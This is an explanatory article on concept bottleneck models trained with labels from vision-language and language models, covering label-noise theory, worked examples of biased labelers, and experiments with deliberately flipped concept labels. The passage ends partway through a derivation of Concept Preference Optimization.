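# What concepts an interpretable model learns when an AI labels its training data

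## How concept labels train an interpretable model, and where an AI takes over the labeling

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that computes its output in two stages. It first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present in the input, then computes its output only from those estimates. A concept here is a named property that a person could in principle check, such as "a red head" in a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" in a knee x-ray. CBMs are built this way so that people can read the intermediate estimates, whereas an ordinary image classifier turns pixels into an answer through millions of unnamed internal numbers.

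Researchers were building face and animal recognizers this way by 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name and introduced a simple way to apply it to modern networks. The literature has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, over 80 percent of which deal only with images.

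The first stage of a CBM learns from training examples with concept labels, each of which records whether one concept is present in one example. People used to supply these labels. Now another AI model often does, and the same AI may also write the list of concepts and grade the finished CBM. The trained CBM still shows its user the words "a red head", but it is no longer obvious whether they reflect a person's idea of a red head or the AI's.

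### One photograph, step by step

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker. The first stage of the model turns the photograph into one number per concept, scaled so that 0 is the average over the training images. The second stage is a single linear layer, which computes a total for each species by multiplying every concept's number by a weight for that species and adding up the products. The model predicts the species with the highest total.

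Suppose the photograph scores 2.5 on "a red head" and −1.0 on "a rosy breast", and the weights of these concepts for "red-headed woodpecker" are 0.8 and −0.3. The red head contributes 2.0 and the missing rosy breast contributes 0.3, for a total of 2.3. A species with a rosy breast might have weights of 0 and 0.9, which give a total of −0.9. The explanation of the decision is just the list of these products, sorted by size. In the real example, "a red head" came first, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counted in the woodpecker's favor.

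A user can also read the weights without looking at a particular photograph. In a model that Oikarinen and colleagues built for ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs, the concept "citrus fruit" contributes to both "orange" and "lemon", while concepts for orange and yellow colors distinguish the two. This only works if the list of weights is short. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, so its designers pushed most weights to zero and kept between 25 and 35 per class.

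### The two losses

Training adjusts a network so as to shrink a loss, a number that measures how far its output lies from the right answer. A CBM has two. Write c₁ to cₖ for the k concept labels of one image (1 for present, 0 for absent) and p₁ to pₖ for the probabilities that the first stage assigns to those concepts. The concept loss is

concept loss = −Σⱼ [ cⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ) ]

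If the label for "a red head" is 1 and the network gives the concept a probability of 0.9, the concept adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3. The task loss is likewise minus the logarithm of the probability that the second stage gives to the correct species.

The concept loss doesn't check whether a label matches the photograph. If the labeler (the person or AI that assigns the labels) repeatedly marks "red head" as 0 for birds whose heads are plainly red, the loss falls as the network learns to predict that similar birds don't have red heads.

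Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining the two losses. In independent training, the first stage learns from images and concept labels, and the second stage learns separately from concept labels and species. In sequential training, the first stage learns in the same way, and the second stage then learns from the first stage's predictions. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimize

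task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ is a positive number that the designer picks. As λ approaches 0 the concept labels stop mattering, and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow middle. As λ grows, joint training approaches the sequential kind.

Whether the two stages are trained jointly or separately affects what the concepts mean. In joint training, the task loss also updates the first stage, so the network can shift a concept away from its label when doing so helps identify the species. Koh and colleagues saw this as a chance to refine the concepts and favored joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, doubted that the refined concepts were still the intended ones. Training the stages separately prevents the task loss from changing the concepts, but *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*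 (2025) describes a drawback of the independent scheme, in which the second stage learns from clean labels but receives the first stage's imperfect predictions when the model is used.

### What the human labels were for

Before training, the unit that will represent "bone spur" is interchangeable with its neighbors. Training on the labels ties it to bone spurs. In the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists had assessed ten such features, which radiologists also use to grade the severity of a patient's arthritis. So the concept names had a meaning before the model existed, and the model's likely users already understood it.

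Two uses of a CBM, inspection and intervention, depend on that tie. In inspection, a radiologist reads the predicted concepts and judges whether they fit the x-ray. In intervention, a person changes a concept's value by hand to correct or steer the output. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who notices that the supposed bone spur is an artifact of the image. She sets the value to "absent", and the second stage recomputes the grade. Oikarinen and colleagues give a real example, in which their model misclassified a photograph of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat. Setting the concept "a hat" to zero was enough to produce the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds that interventions can provide hints, since an expert can enter what she knows before the model has processed the image, in a vocabulary that she and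 the model share.

All of this can fail without anyone noticing if the model and the person use the same concept names for different things. If the unit called "bone spur" actually responds to a bright mark that one hospital's equipment leaves near the joint, the radiologist who switches the unit off removes the influence of the mark, and her knowledge about the spur does not inform the prediction. Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to give meaningful results where predicted concepts do not match the true ones.

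Even when the labels are correct, a concept prediction can contain information that helps the final output but is not part of the concept's meaning. This is called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the task is to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the only two concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contain no 4s or 5s, so every concept label is "absent" and the labels carry no information about the task. But the predicted probabilities still differ slightly from image to image, depending on how much each digit looks like a 4 or a 5, and a second stage can use those differences to do better than guessing. The two stages were trained one after the other, so joint training did not cause the leakage.

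Espinosa Zarlenga states the idea formally. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the correct output, and let I(A; B) stand for the amount of information that A carries about B. Leakage from the task is present when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A concept can also leak information about another concept in the same sense. Most researchers treat this as a defect, and one remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the second stage, which often lowers accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field is too hostile to leakage, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognize reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless some information about scales gets through another way. This is a fair argument that leakage is useful, but it also means that a unit may carry more information than its name indicates, which makes it harder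 to say whose concept it is. Leakage is also a separate problem from bad labels, since a model can leak even when every label is right and can reproduce a labeler's mistake without leaking anything.

### From annotators to models

Koh and colleagues listed the need for concept labels as a drawback in 2020. Labeling their 11,788 bird photographs for 112 concepts requires about 1.3 million separate judgments. Labeling the million or more photographs in ImageNet for 4,505 concepts would take more than 4.5 billion. In medicine, each judgment also needs a specialist.

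In 2022 Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou presented the post-hoc CBM. One version needed no annotators because an AI model matched images to concepts from ConceptNet, an existing database of general knowledge. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, in *Language in a Bottle* (late 2022), and Oikarinen and colleagues (early 2023) had an AI write the list of concepts too. Both groups used two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and CLIP. GPT-3, a language model, wrote the concepts in response to prompts such as one asking for the most important features for recognizing a given class. CLIP replaced the annotators. It is a vision-language model (VLM), a model that relates images and text. It converts a photograph and a phrase into two lists of numbers, and the closer the two lists are, the better the phrase should fit the photograph.

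The two systems used CLIP's scores differently. Yang and colleagues fed them straight into the final layer, so the finished model's concepts are CLIP's own. Oikarinen and colleagues added a new layer to a different image network and trained its outputs to rise and fall with CLIP's scores across the training images. In this second arrangement, CLIP is the labeler, and the model that learns from its labels is the student. This method took hours instead of an annotation campaign, and it produced the first CBM at the scale of ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues expected it to work best where CLIP works well, and they still recommended expert labels, where these exist, for specialized fields such as medicine.

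Later systems often ask a VLM directly whether a concept is present in an image. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, start from patterns inside an already trained classifier. They show OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a pattern and ten that do not, and ask it to name the pattern. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. The researchers send these images in grids of 25 because this is much cheaper than sending them one at a time, though slightly less accurate. Even so, they judged labeling the full dataset computationally infeasible.

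*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole procedure as distilling a VLM's concepts into a CBM. If that is right, the CBM primarily learns the VLM's concept of "red head", so its concept matches a birdwatcher's only as far as the VLM's does.

### Three jobs for an AI

"The AI labels the data" can cover three different jobs, and each can bring something different into the student.

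The first step is to choose the concept vocabulary, the list of concepts that the student will learn to recognize. This list determines which questions the labeler answers about each image, so even perfect labeling cannot correct a poor choice of concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues note that GPT-3 sometimes omits concepts that matter for a class, and that two species of snake may differ by patterns too fine to put into words. Language models also propose concepts that no photograph could show, such as "spicy" or "loud".

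The second job is assigning the labels, which introduces both random and systematic errors. Random errors do not depend on the content of the example, as when an annotator's finger slips. Systematic errors recur on a recognizable kind of example, as when a labeler marks "outdoors" wherever there is grass, including on a photograph of an indoor football pitch. Random errors tend to cancel when many labels are pooled, but systematic errors remain because every label in the pool is biased in the same direction.

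Human labels contain both random and systematic errors. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species: if most crows in the data had the label "black wings", every crow got it. The vote corrects occasional mistakes but also creates a small systematic error. A young red-headed woodpecker, for example, has a gray-brown head, but the vote labels it red. Different annotators have different biases, some of which offset one another, whereas a single AI model applies the same biases to every image. Debole and colleagues worry that VLMs, which sometimes report things that are not there or rely on misleading cues, may pass these defects on to the models trained on their labels.

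The third job is grading. An LLM judge is a language model that scores labels or outputs in place of a person. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a judge from the French company Mistral used for the Steerling-8B language model. The judge receives a concept's name, a one-sentence description and the words most strongly tied to the concept inside the model, and returns a rating from 1 to 5. *CBX-Bench* (2026) has a panel of models that take both images and text judge the explanations of CBMs. Judges can have blind spots. A judge that also associates grass with the outdoors will approve the label on the football pitch. A judge that sees only a list of words cannot detect that the labels behind them were wrong on particular examples, however good its own grasp of the concept. Catching such cases requires checking the labeler against reference labels, usually from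 people or from the program that generated the data.

In practice, the jobs overlap. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a pipeline in which AI models both name the candidate concepts and score which are good enough to keep. Oikarinen and colleagues delete any concept that CLIP does not detect strongly in the training images. This is sensible, but it can remove concepts that CLIP is bad at recognizing before they show up as labeling errors. Debole and colleagues deliberately separate the first two jobs by giving every VLM-labeled model they test the experts' own list of concepts, so any disagreement with the experts has to come from the labels or the training.

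## What theory says a student learns from another model's labels

Debole and colleagues described this kind of training as distilling a VLM's concepts into the student. A short calculation shows how accurate that description is for an idealized student. Statisticians have studied classifiers trained on faulty labels since the 1960s, and a concept label is a yes-or-no label of the kind they studied. Their results show which of a labeler's errors a student can overcome and which it will reproduce.

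### The student's target

The concept loss has a separate term for each concept, so it is enough to look at one. Let η(x) be the probability that the concept is present in an input x. It can lie between 0 and 1 if the input leaves the matter open, as with a bird whose head is in shadow. Let m(x) be the probability that the labeler marks the concept as present, and s the probability that the student predicts. Over many labels for inputs like x, the average loss is

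average loss = −[ m(x) log s + (1 − m(x)) log(1 − s) ]

The true probability η(x) doesn't appear anywhere in this expression. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives m(x)/s = (1 − m(x))/(1 − s), which has one solution:

s = m(x)

Suppose the labeler marks "red head" as present in 30 percent of bird photographs of a certain kind. A student that predicts 0.3 for them has an average loss of 0.61. Predicting 0.5 would raise the loss to 0.69, and predicting 0.1 would raise it to 0.76. These losses would be the same even if every bird had a red head.

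Cross-entropy, the loss used here, is what statisticians call a proper loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) state in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for any proper loss, the predictor with the lowest expected loss among all possible predictors predicts the true probability of the label. If an AI assigns the label, this is m(x), the probability that the AI says "present". Many AI labelers give the same answer each time they see the same input. In that case m(x) is always 0 or 1, and the target of a student that sees everything the labeler saw is the labeler's answers.

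More labels from the same labeler help the student estimate m(x) more precisely, but they don't move m(x) closer to η(x). Suppose that for some kind of image η(x) is 0.9 and m(x) is 0.6. An estimate of m(x) from 100 labels is typically off by about 0.05, and one from 10,000 labels by about 0.005. As labels are added, the estimate approaches 0.6, which is still 0.3 below η(x).

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes a model's risk, which is how often it is wrong, from its disagreement rate, which is how often it differs from labels that may themselves be wrong. Training on an AI's labels lowers the disagreement rate, but whether it also lowers the risk depends on the kind of errors the AI makes.

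### Random flips

The mildest case is a labeler that reverses each correct label with probability p, whatever the input. It marks a concept as present either by leaving a true "present" alone or by reversing a true "absent", so

m(x) = (1 − p)η(x) + p(1 − η(x)) = (1 − 2p)η(x) + p

With p = 0.1, an input that certainly contains the concept gets a target of 0.9, one that certainly lacks it gets 0.1, and one with an even chance of containing it stays at 0.5. As long as p is below 0.5, every other probability moves toward 0.5 without crossing it, so a student that answers "present" above 0.5 makes the same decisions as if the labels had been perfect. At p = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the student learns the opposite of the concept.

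Random flips do make learning slower. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) derives an error bound for students trained on faulty labels. When labels are flipped at random at rate p, the part of the error that shrinks with more data is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2p). To offset this, a student needs about 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10 percent, and 25 times as much at 40 percent.

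Label errors also distort the student's probabilities. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that 0.5 is the only threshold that doesn't need adjusting. At p = 0.1, flagging inputs with at least a 90 percent chance of containing the concept requires a threshold of 0.82. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found that confidence fell below accuracy in every model they trained on deliberately corrupted labels. In a CBM, a linear second stage trained on the student's own predictions can compensate with larger weights. But a person inspecting the concepts will read 0.9 as slight doubt, when at p = 0.1 it means the concept is certainly present.

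### Errors that depend on the example

Most labelers make some mistakes more readily than others. Let a(x) be the probability that the labeler misses the concept when it is present in x, and b(x) the probability that it marks the concept when it is absent. Menon and colleagues and Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, both start from the same general formula:

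m(x) = (1 − a(x))η(x) + b(x)(1 − η(x))

If a and b differ from each other but are the same for all inputs, the student's decision boundary moves. Its threshold of 0.5 now corresponds to a true probability of

(0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

If a labeler misses 40 percent of real cases and raises false alarms on 2 percent of the others, a student trained on its labels answers "present" only when the true probability is above 0.83. With 5 percent misses and 30 percent false alarms, that threshold is 0.31. In both cases the student still decides clear-cut inputs correctly and goes wrong on borderline ones. Anyone who knows the two error rates, a and b, can reverse the formula and recover the true probability η(x). *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) describes how researchers estimate the two rates from anchor points, which are inputs whose true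 label is certain.

Error rates that vary from input to input can be harmless. A labeler might be wrong on 40 percent of blurry photographs and 2 percent of sharp ones, but the boundary does not move if misses and false alarms are equally likely for each photograph and both stay below one half. Zhu and colleagues prove that this is the only pattern of errors that leaves the boundary in place for every possible concept. If each input clearly has or clearly lacks the concept, the labeler only needs to be right more often than wrong on each input.

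Labeling errors change the student's answer more easily when the input is ambiguous. Suppose a text has a 60 percent chance of being hostile, and the labeler misses 30 percent of hostile texts like it and wrongly marks 10 percent of harmless ones as hostile. The student's target is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46, which is below 0.5, so its answer flips to "absent".

More labels of the same kind don't help on inputs where the labeler's usual answer is wrong. If such inputs make up a share ε of the data, Zhu and colleagues show that any training method that uses only these labels can, in the worst case, have an extra error of at least ε/2. Training as if the labels were correct has an extra error of at most ε, plus a part that shrinks with more data. So in the worst case, more sophisticated methods can do only a little better.

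The proof by Im and Grigas shows why no algorithm can get around this. In one case, two thirds of a group of similar texts are hostile, and the labeler misses a quarter of the hostile ones. In another case, one third are hostile, and the labeler wrongly marks a quarter of the harmless ones as hostile. The right decision for the group is "hostile" in the first case and "harmless" in the second, but half of the texts get the label "hostile" in both, so the labels look the same however many the student sees. To tell the cases apart, the student needs correctly labeled examples or an assumption about how the labeler errs.

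The labeler's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the lasting damage to the student. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of everyday photographs in which 40 percent of the human labels were wrong. Based on models fitted to the correct and the faulty labels, they conjecture that the most likely label is wrong for at most about 4 percent of the photographs. If they are right, a student can average away much of the human error.

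There is less reason to expect this of an AI labeler. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares a language model's labels with artificially corrupted ones that have a similar overall error rate. The language model's accuracy varies more from class to class, and its mistakes depend on how the classes are related. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) estimates separate error rates for each cluster of similar inputs. Diochnos warns that labels from a trained model can be wrong more than half the time in some regions of the data, where a student will copy the mistake.

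### Two labelers of hostile texts

Suppose that of 10,000 texts, 1,000 are hostile and 9,000 are harmless, with no borderline cases. Of the harmless texts, 800 are in a particular dialect. Labeler A reverses 10 percent of the labels at random, so it misses 100 hostile texts and marks 900 harmless ones as hostile. Labeler B finds every hostile text but also marks all 800 harmless dialect texts as hostile. Each labeler trains its own student, and both students have enough data and capacity to reach their targets.

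A's student has a target of 0.9 for hostile texts and 0.1 for harmless ones, so it sorts all 10,000 texts correctly at a threshold of 0.5. B's student has a target of 1 for hostile texts and for harmless dialect texts, and 0 for everything else, so it has learned the concept "hostile or dialect".

| | Labeler A | Labeler B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10% | 8% |
| Texts marked hostile | 1,800 | 1,800 |
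| Share of those marks that are right | 50% | 56% |
| Share of the student's "hostile" answers that are right | 100% | 56% |
| Student's accuracy against the truth | 100% | 92% |
| Student's agreement with its own labeler | 90% | 100% |

B looks better on every measure of the labels. A spot check of 100 labels would find about ten errors for A and eight for B. The usual test of a student compares its predictions with labels held back from training, and it also favors B. A's student scores 90 percent because it is right where A's labels are wrong. B's student makes the same mistakes as B, so it scores 100 percent. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that scores against faulty labels can substantially overstate a model's real accuracy. They can also understate it, as they do for A's student.

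Held-out labels from A can still show which of two students is better. If A's errors are random flips with probability p, a student's disagreement rate with A's labels is p + (1 − 2p) times its risk, so the student that agrees more with A also has the lower risk. The ranking is unreliable when each student is scored on a different labeler's labels.

Relabeling also fails to remove errors that the labeler repeats. If A labels every text three times with fresh random errors and the majority wins, its error rate falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, but B's stays at 8 percent. Khan and Misri ran a similar check on their training data. A second pass labeled each text without seeing the intended answer, and they dropped any text where the two labels differed. They point out that this check cannot remove an error that both passes make.

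If B were less consistent and marked harmless dialect texts as hostile 40 percent of the time, their target would be 0.4, and a student deciding at 0.5 would call all of them harmless. If B marked 60 percent of them as hostile, or 480 of the 800, the student would call all 800 hostile. A student can thus remove a bias that appears in a minority of the labels for such texts, or apply one that appears in a majority to all of them. A CBM that passes probabilities to its second stage, rather than yes-or-no answers, would still pass on the 0.4.

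### Labels that only record presence

An AI that lists the concepts it notices in a text produces positive-only labels, which don't show whether the unlisted concepts are absent. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the theory of learning from such data. One of its examples is medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. A missing entry can mean that the patient doesn't have the disease or that nobody noticed it. Developers often treat every missing label as "absent" anyway, because ordinary training methods then work without changes.

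If the labeler never marks an absent concept and records a random share r of the present ones, the general formula reduces to

m(x) = r × η(x)

Suppose Labeler C marks a random 300 of the 1,000 hostile texts as hostile and leaves every other text unlabeled. If a missing label counts as "harmless", only 7 percent of C's labels are wrong, a lower share than for A or B. But C's student has a target of 0.3 for hostile texts and 0 for harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing, so it misses every hostile text but still agrees with 97 percent of C's labels.

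The damage is repairable in this case because hostile texts still rank above harmless ones, and dividing the student's predictions by r restores the true probabilities. But r can't be estimated from the labels alone. A prediction of 0.3 could mean that all texts of this kind are hostile and C records 30 percent of them, or that 30 percent are hostile and C records them all. Bekker and Davis list assumptions that would make it possible to estimate r. For example, if a recognizable group of texts are all hostile, r is the share of that group with a label.

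If C detects some forms of hostility more reliably than others, the student can even rank texts in the wrong order. Suppose C records 80 percent of hostile texts that contain a slur but only 20 percent of those that express quiet contempt. A text that quotes a slur and is 50 percent likely to be hostile then gets a target of 0.4, while a contemptuous text that is 90 percent likely to be hostile gets 0.18. The student's concept of hostility shifts toward "contains a slur", even though C never marked a harmless text as hostile.

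If the labeler records real cases at random, positive-only labels can be used to estimate a student's recall (the share of real cases it finds) but not its precision (the share of its "present" answers that are right). When the student flags a text that has no label, it could be a false alarm or a case the labeler missed.

In the limiting case, r = 0, the labeler never records the concept, so the student's target is 0 for every input, whether or not the concept is present. More generally, according to Menon and colleagues, the label is independent of the concept when the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 1.

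If the concept is missing from the vocabulary, the student has no output for it. Suppose the vocabulary contains "hostile" but not "dialect". B's student responds to dialect, but its user sees only a high score for "hostile". Correcting B's labels would remove the false "hostile" scores without giving the student a separate concept of dialect.

### Where real students depart from the theory

The result s = m(x) holds for a student with unlimited data and capacity, trained on the concept loss alone. Joint training violates the last condition because it adds the task loss. The result also does not cover inputs unlike the training data. If the collection had contained no dialect texts, B's labels would not have reflected its bias, and the student's answers on dialect would have depended on how it generalized from other texts.

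When a model has limited capacity, even random label flips can cause errors that more data does not fix. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping classes that made up 90 and 10 percent of the data, and flipped 30 percent of the labels at random. Two of the three methods they tested came close to the best possible error rate of 7 percent as the data grew. The third, linear discriminant analysis, draws a straight boundary on the assumption that both classes have the same bell-shaped spread. It did especially well with correct labels, since the assumption was true. With flipped labels, its error rate stayed above 7 percent even with more data. In theory, this happens almost whenever the two classes differ in size. Such differences are common in concept labels because many concepts are rare.

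A student with ample capacity but too little data can memorize individual mistakes instead of averaging over them, so A's student might reproduce some of A's random errors. Zhu and colleagues found that training a whole network on noisy labels led to this kind of overfitting, while a linear classifier on top of an already trained network was much more robust. This result is encouraging for CBMs that add a concept layer to an existing network, like those of Oikarinen and colleagues, but it concerns random errors more than shared ones like B's.

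Regularization, which penalizes complicated or overconfident models during training, also keeps the student from matching m(x) exactly. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) shows that random label flips also discourage confident predictions, because on average they act like an added penalty equal to the model's loss on purely random labels. Whether regularization weakens a systematic error depends on how simply the student can represent that error. If the student's internal features make dialect easy to detect, it can easily learn the rule "hostile or dialect". Otherwise, it may fail to copy the error and end up closer to the truth than B.

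The student's earlier training matters for the same reason. A student that already represents hostility well may settle on that concept after a few thousand of B's labels, before it has fitted the dialect texts. Researchers have trained students that outperform their labelers. But with enough further training on B's labels, the concept loss still pushes the student toward "hostile or dialect".

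## Experiments that corrupt concept labels on purpose

If a dataset already has good concept labels, researchers can easily test how bad ones affect a real student. They flip a known share of the labels, train a CBM on the corrupted labels and score it against the original ones. Two groups did this in 2025, and both found large drops in performance at error rates that an ideal student would overcome.

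### Flipped labels on birds and other animals

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, used two image collections. CUB, the bird collection that Koh and colleagues worked with, has 200 species, 112 concepts and 5,994 training photographs. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts. Park and colleagues reversed each concept label independently with a fixed probability of up to 40 percent. In their main experiments they trained the two stages independently, so the second stage also learned from corrupted concept labels. On CUB, they found:

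| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 74.3% | 57.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% | 4.0% |
| Concepts correct | 96.5% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| Species correct after setting every concept to its true value | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 89.4% | 53.1% |

Corrupting the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as corrupting both the concept and species labels, while random errors in the species labels alone did much less. The concept alignment score, which measures how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts, fell from 84.3 percent to 71.8 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped and to 58.4 percent with 40 percent flipped. On AwA2, task accuracy fell less at first, from 86.5 percent to 77.1 percent with 30 percent of labels flipped, but dropped to 41.9 percent with 40 percent flipped.

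The last row of the table shows that with 40 percent of the labels flipped, a user who intervenes to correct all 112 concepts gets a worse result than the clean model gives without intervention. The second stage learned its weights from corrupted labels, so it makes wrong predictions even from correct concepts.

Although the flips were uniform, some concepts lost much more accuracy than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23 percent of concepts were susceptible. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the model predicted susceptible concepts correctly 39.6 percent of the time and the others 98.6 percent of the time. Similar concepts lost accuracy when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the model's decision were all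 susceptible. This explains how a model can predict 85 percent of concepts correctly but misidentify almost every bird.

Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous, and they also point to their rarity. Suppose a concept is present in 10 percent of photographs. If 40 percent of its labels are flipped, 42 percent of photographs are labeled "present", and only one in seven of those labels is right.

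### Why a bottleneck suffers more

An end-to-end classifier trains only on photographs and species labels, so flipped concept labels can't affect it. A CBM predicts the species from its predicted concepts, so errors in those concepts add up. At a concept accuracy of 85.4 percent, it gets an average of 16 of the 112 concepts wrong per bird. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* points out that a linear second stage can also amplify errors in concepts with large weights. In CUB, the concepts with large weights are mostly the susceptible ones.

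CBMs can tolerate errors in the task labels better than end-to-end networks, though. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, with one concept for each row, column and block. When they flipped 30 percent of the task labels ("valid" or "invalid") instead of the concept labels, the end-to-end network lost about twenty points of accuracy and the CBM lost about five.

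Joint training protects task accuracy but makes the concepts less accurate. With 40 percent of the concept labels flipped, the jointly trained model of Park and colleagues still identified 50.1 percent of the birds. Its concept accuracy was 57.3 percent, slightly below the 60 percent of labels left intact. Three newer CBM designs had similar results, with 54 to 56 percent of birds and 60 to 62 percent of concepts correct. These models must be relying on leakage to identify the species. Someone who looked only at task accuracy would prefer them to the independently trained model, whose concepts are much more accurate.

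### Why the theorem still holds

In theory, randomly flipping labels at a rate below 50 percent does not change the ideal student's decisions. This is consistent with the CUB result because the theorem assumes unlimited data and only concerns whether each concept's probability is above or below 0.5.

CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. Before the flips, all photographs of a species share the same concept labels because of the majority vote that Koh and colleagues introduced. A student that treated each species separately could therefore pool 30 labels per concept. The majority of those labels is almost never wrong at 20 percent flips, but it is wrong for about 1 percent of concepts at 30 percent flips and about 14 percent, or 15 of the 112, at 40 percent. With 300 photographs per species, the error rate at 40 percent flips would fall below 0.1 percent. AwA2 has roughly 750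 photographs per species, which is consistent with its smaller losses up to 30 percent flips.

Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for the collapse of AwA2 at 40 percent. A mismatch between the two stages probably contributed. At this flip rate, an ideal first stage outputs 0.6 for a concept that is present and 0.4 for one that is absent, but an independently trained second stage has only ever seen 1 and 0. If a species has weights wⱼ and a constant b, its total changes from

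b + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

to

b + 0.4 Σⱼ wⱼ + 0.2 Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

The part of each species' score that depends on the photograph shrinks to a fifth of its size, and each species gets a bonus or penalty that is the same for every photograph. The model can then predict the wrong species even if every concept's predicted value is on the correct side of 0.5.

Sequential training avoids the mismatch. With 40 percent of concept labels flipped, it raised task accuracy on AwA2 from 41.9 to 70.1 percent, even though the concept predictions were equally accurate. On CUB, it raised task accuracy from 23.3 to 47.0 percent at 30 percent flips but hardly helped at 40 percent, where accuracy was 6.1 percent and the shortage of photographs is most severe.

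### Flatter solutions and targeted corrections

Park and colleagues propose two remedies, one for training and one for when the model is in use. The first is an existing method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small change to the network's weights that would increase the loss most, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss at that worse point. This favors solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. On CUB, SAM raised task accuracy from 50.3 to 54.2 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, and from 4.0 to 5.0 percent with 40 percent flipped. It raised accuracy even more with clean labels, by 4.7 points, so it seems to improve these models generally rather than address label errors specifically.

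The second remedy is to have a person correct the concepts the model is least certain about, those with probabilities closest to 0.5. With 20 percent of labels flipped, correcting the ten least certain concepts per photograph raised the SAM model's accuracy to 85.1 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for ten random ones. With 40 percent flipped, correcting the ten least certain concepts raised accuracy to only 12.4 percent. These gains assume that the person is always right. A few wrong corrections reduced accuracy considerably more in models trained on flipped labels than in models trained on clean ones. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model designed to allow for user mistakes. It was the most robust of the models compared when 10 or 20 percent of the user's answers were wrong.

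### Learning from preferences instead of correct answers

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, note that even perfect labels can become wrong during training. Random cropping, a standard step in training on photographs, may cut off a bird's tail but keep the label for the tail's color. Their alternative to cross-entropy, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), adapts a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. CPO assumes only that a label is better than the network's own guess, not that the label is correct.

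For a single concept, let q be the probability that the network gives to the labeled value. The network also draws a guess at random from its own probabilities, so the guess matches the label with probability q. If q′ is the probability of the value it drew, then

CPO loss = −log σ(log q − log q′), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the guess matches the label, the two logarithms cancel, so the loss is the constant log 2 and the network does not change. If the guess differs, q′ is 1 − q and the loss becomes −log q, which is ordinary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy pushes the network toward the label with a strength of 1 − q. CPO applies the same push only when the guess differs, which happens with probability 1 − q, so its average push is (1 − q)².

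Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort CPO's updates less than cross-entropy's. This supports CPO less than it seems to, because CPO also shrinks the updates from correct labels. Suppose the network gives the true value a probability of 0.9. A correct label produces an update of size 0.1 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under CPO, while a flipped label produces an update in the opposite direction of size 0.9 under cross-entropy and 0.81 under CPO. The flipped label's update is therefore 9 times as large as the correct label's under cross-entropy and 81 times as large under CPO.

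The same formula shows where a CPO student would settle. If a share m of the labels for some kind of input are "present", the pushes balance at a prediction s where

m(1 − s)² = (1 − m)s²

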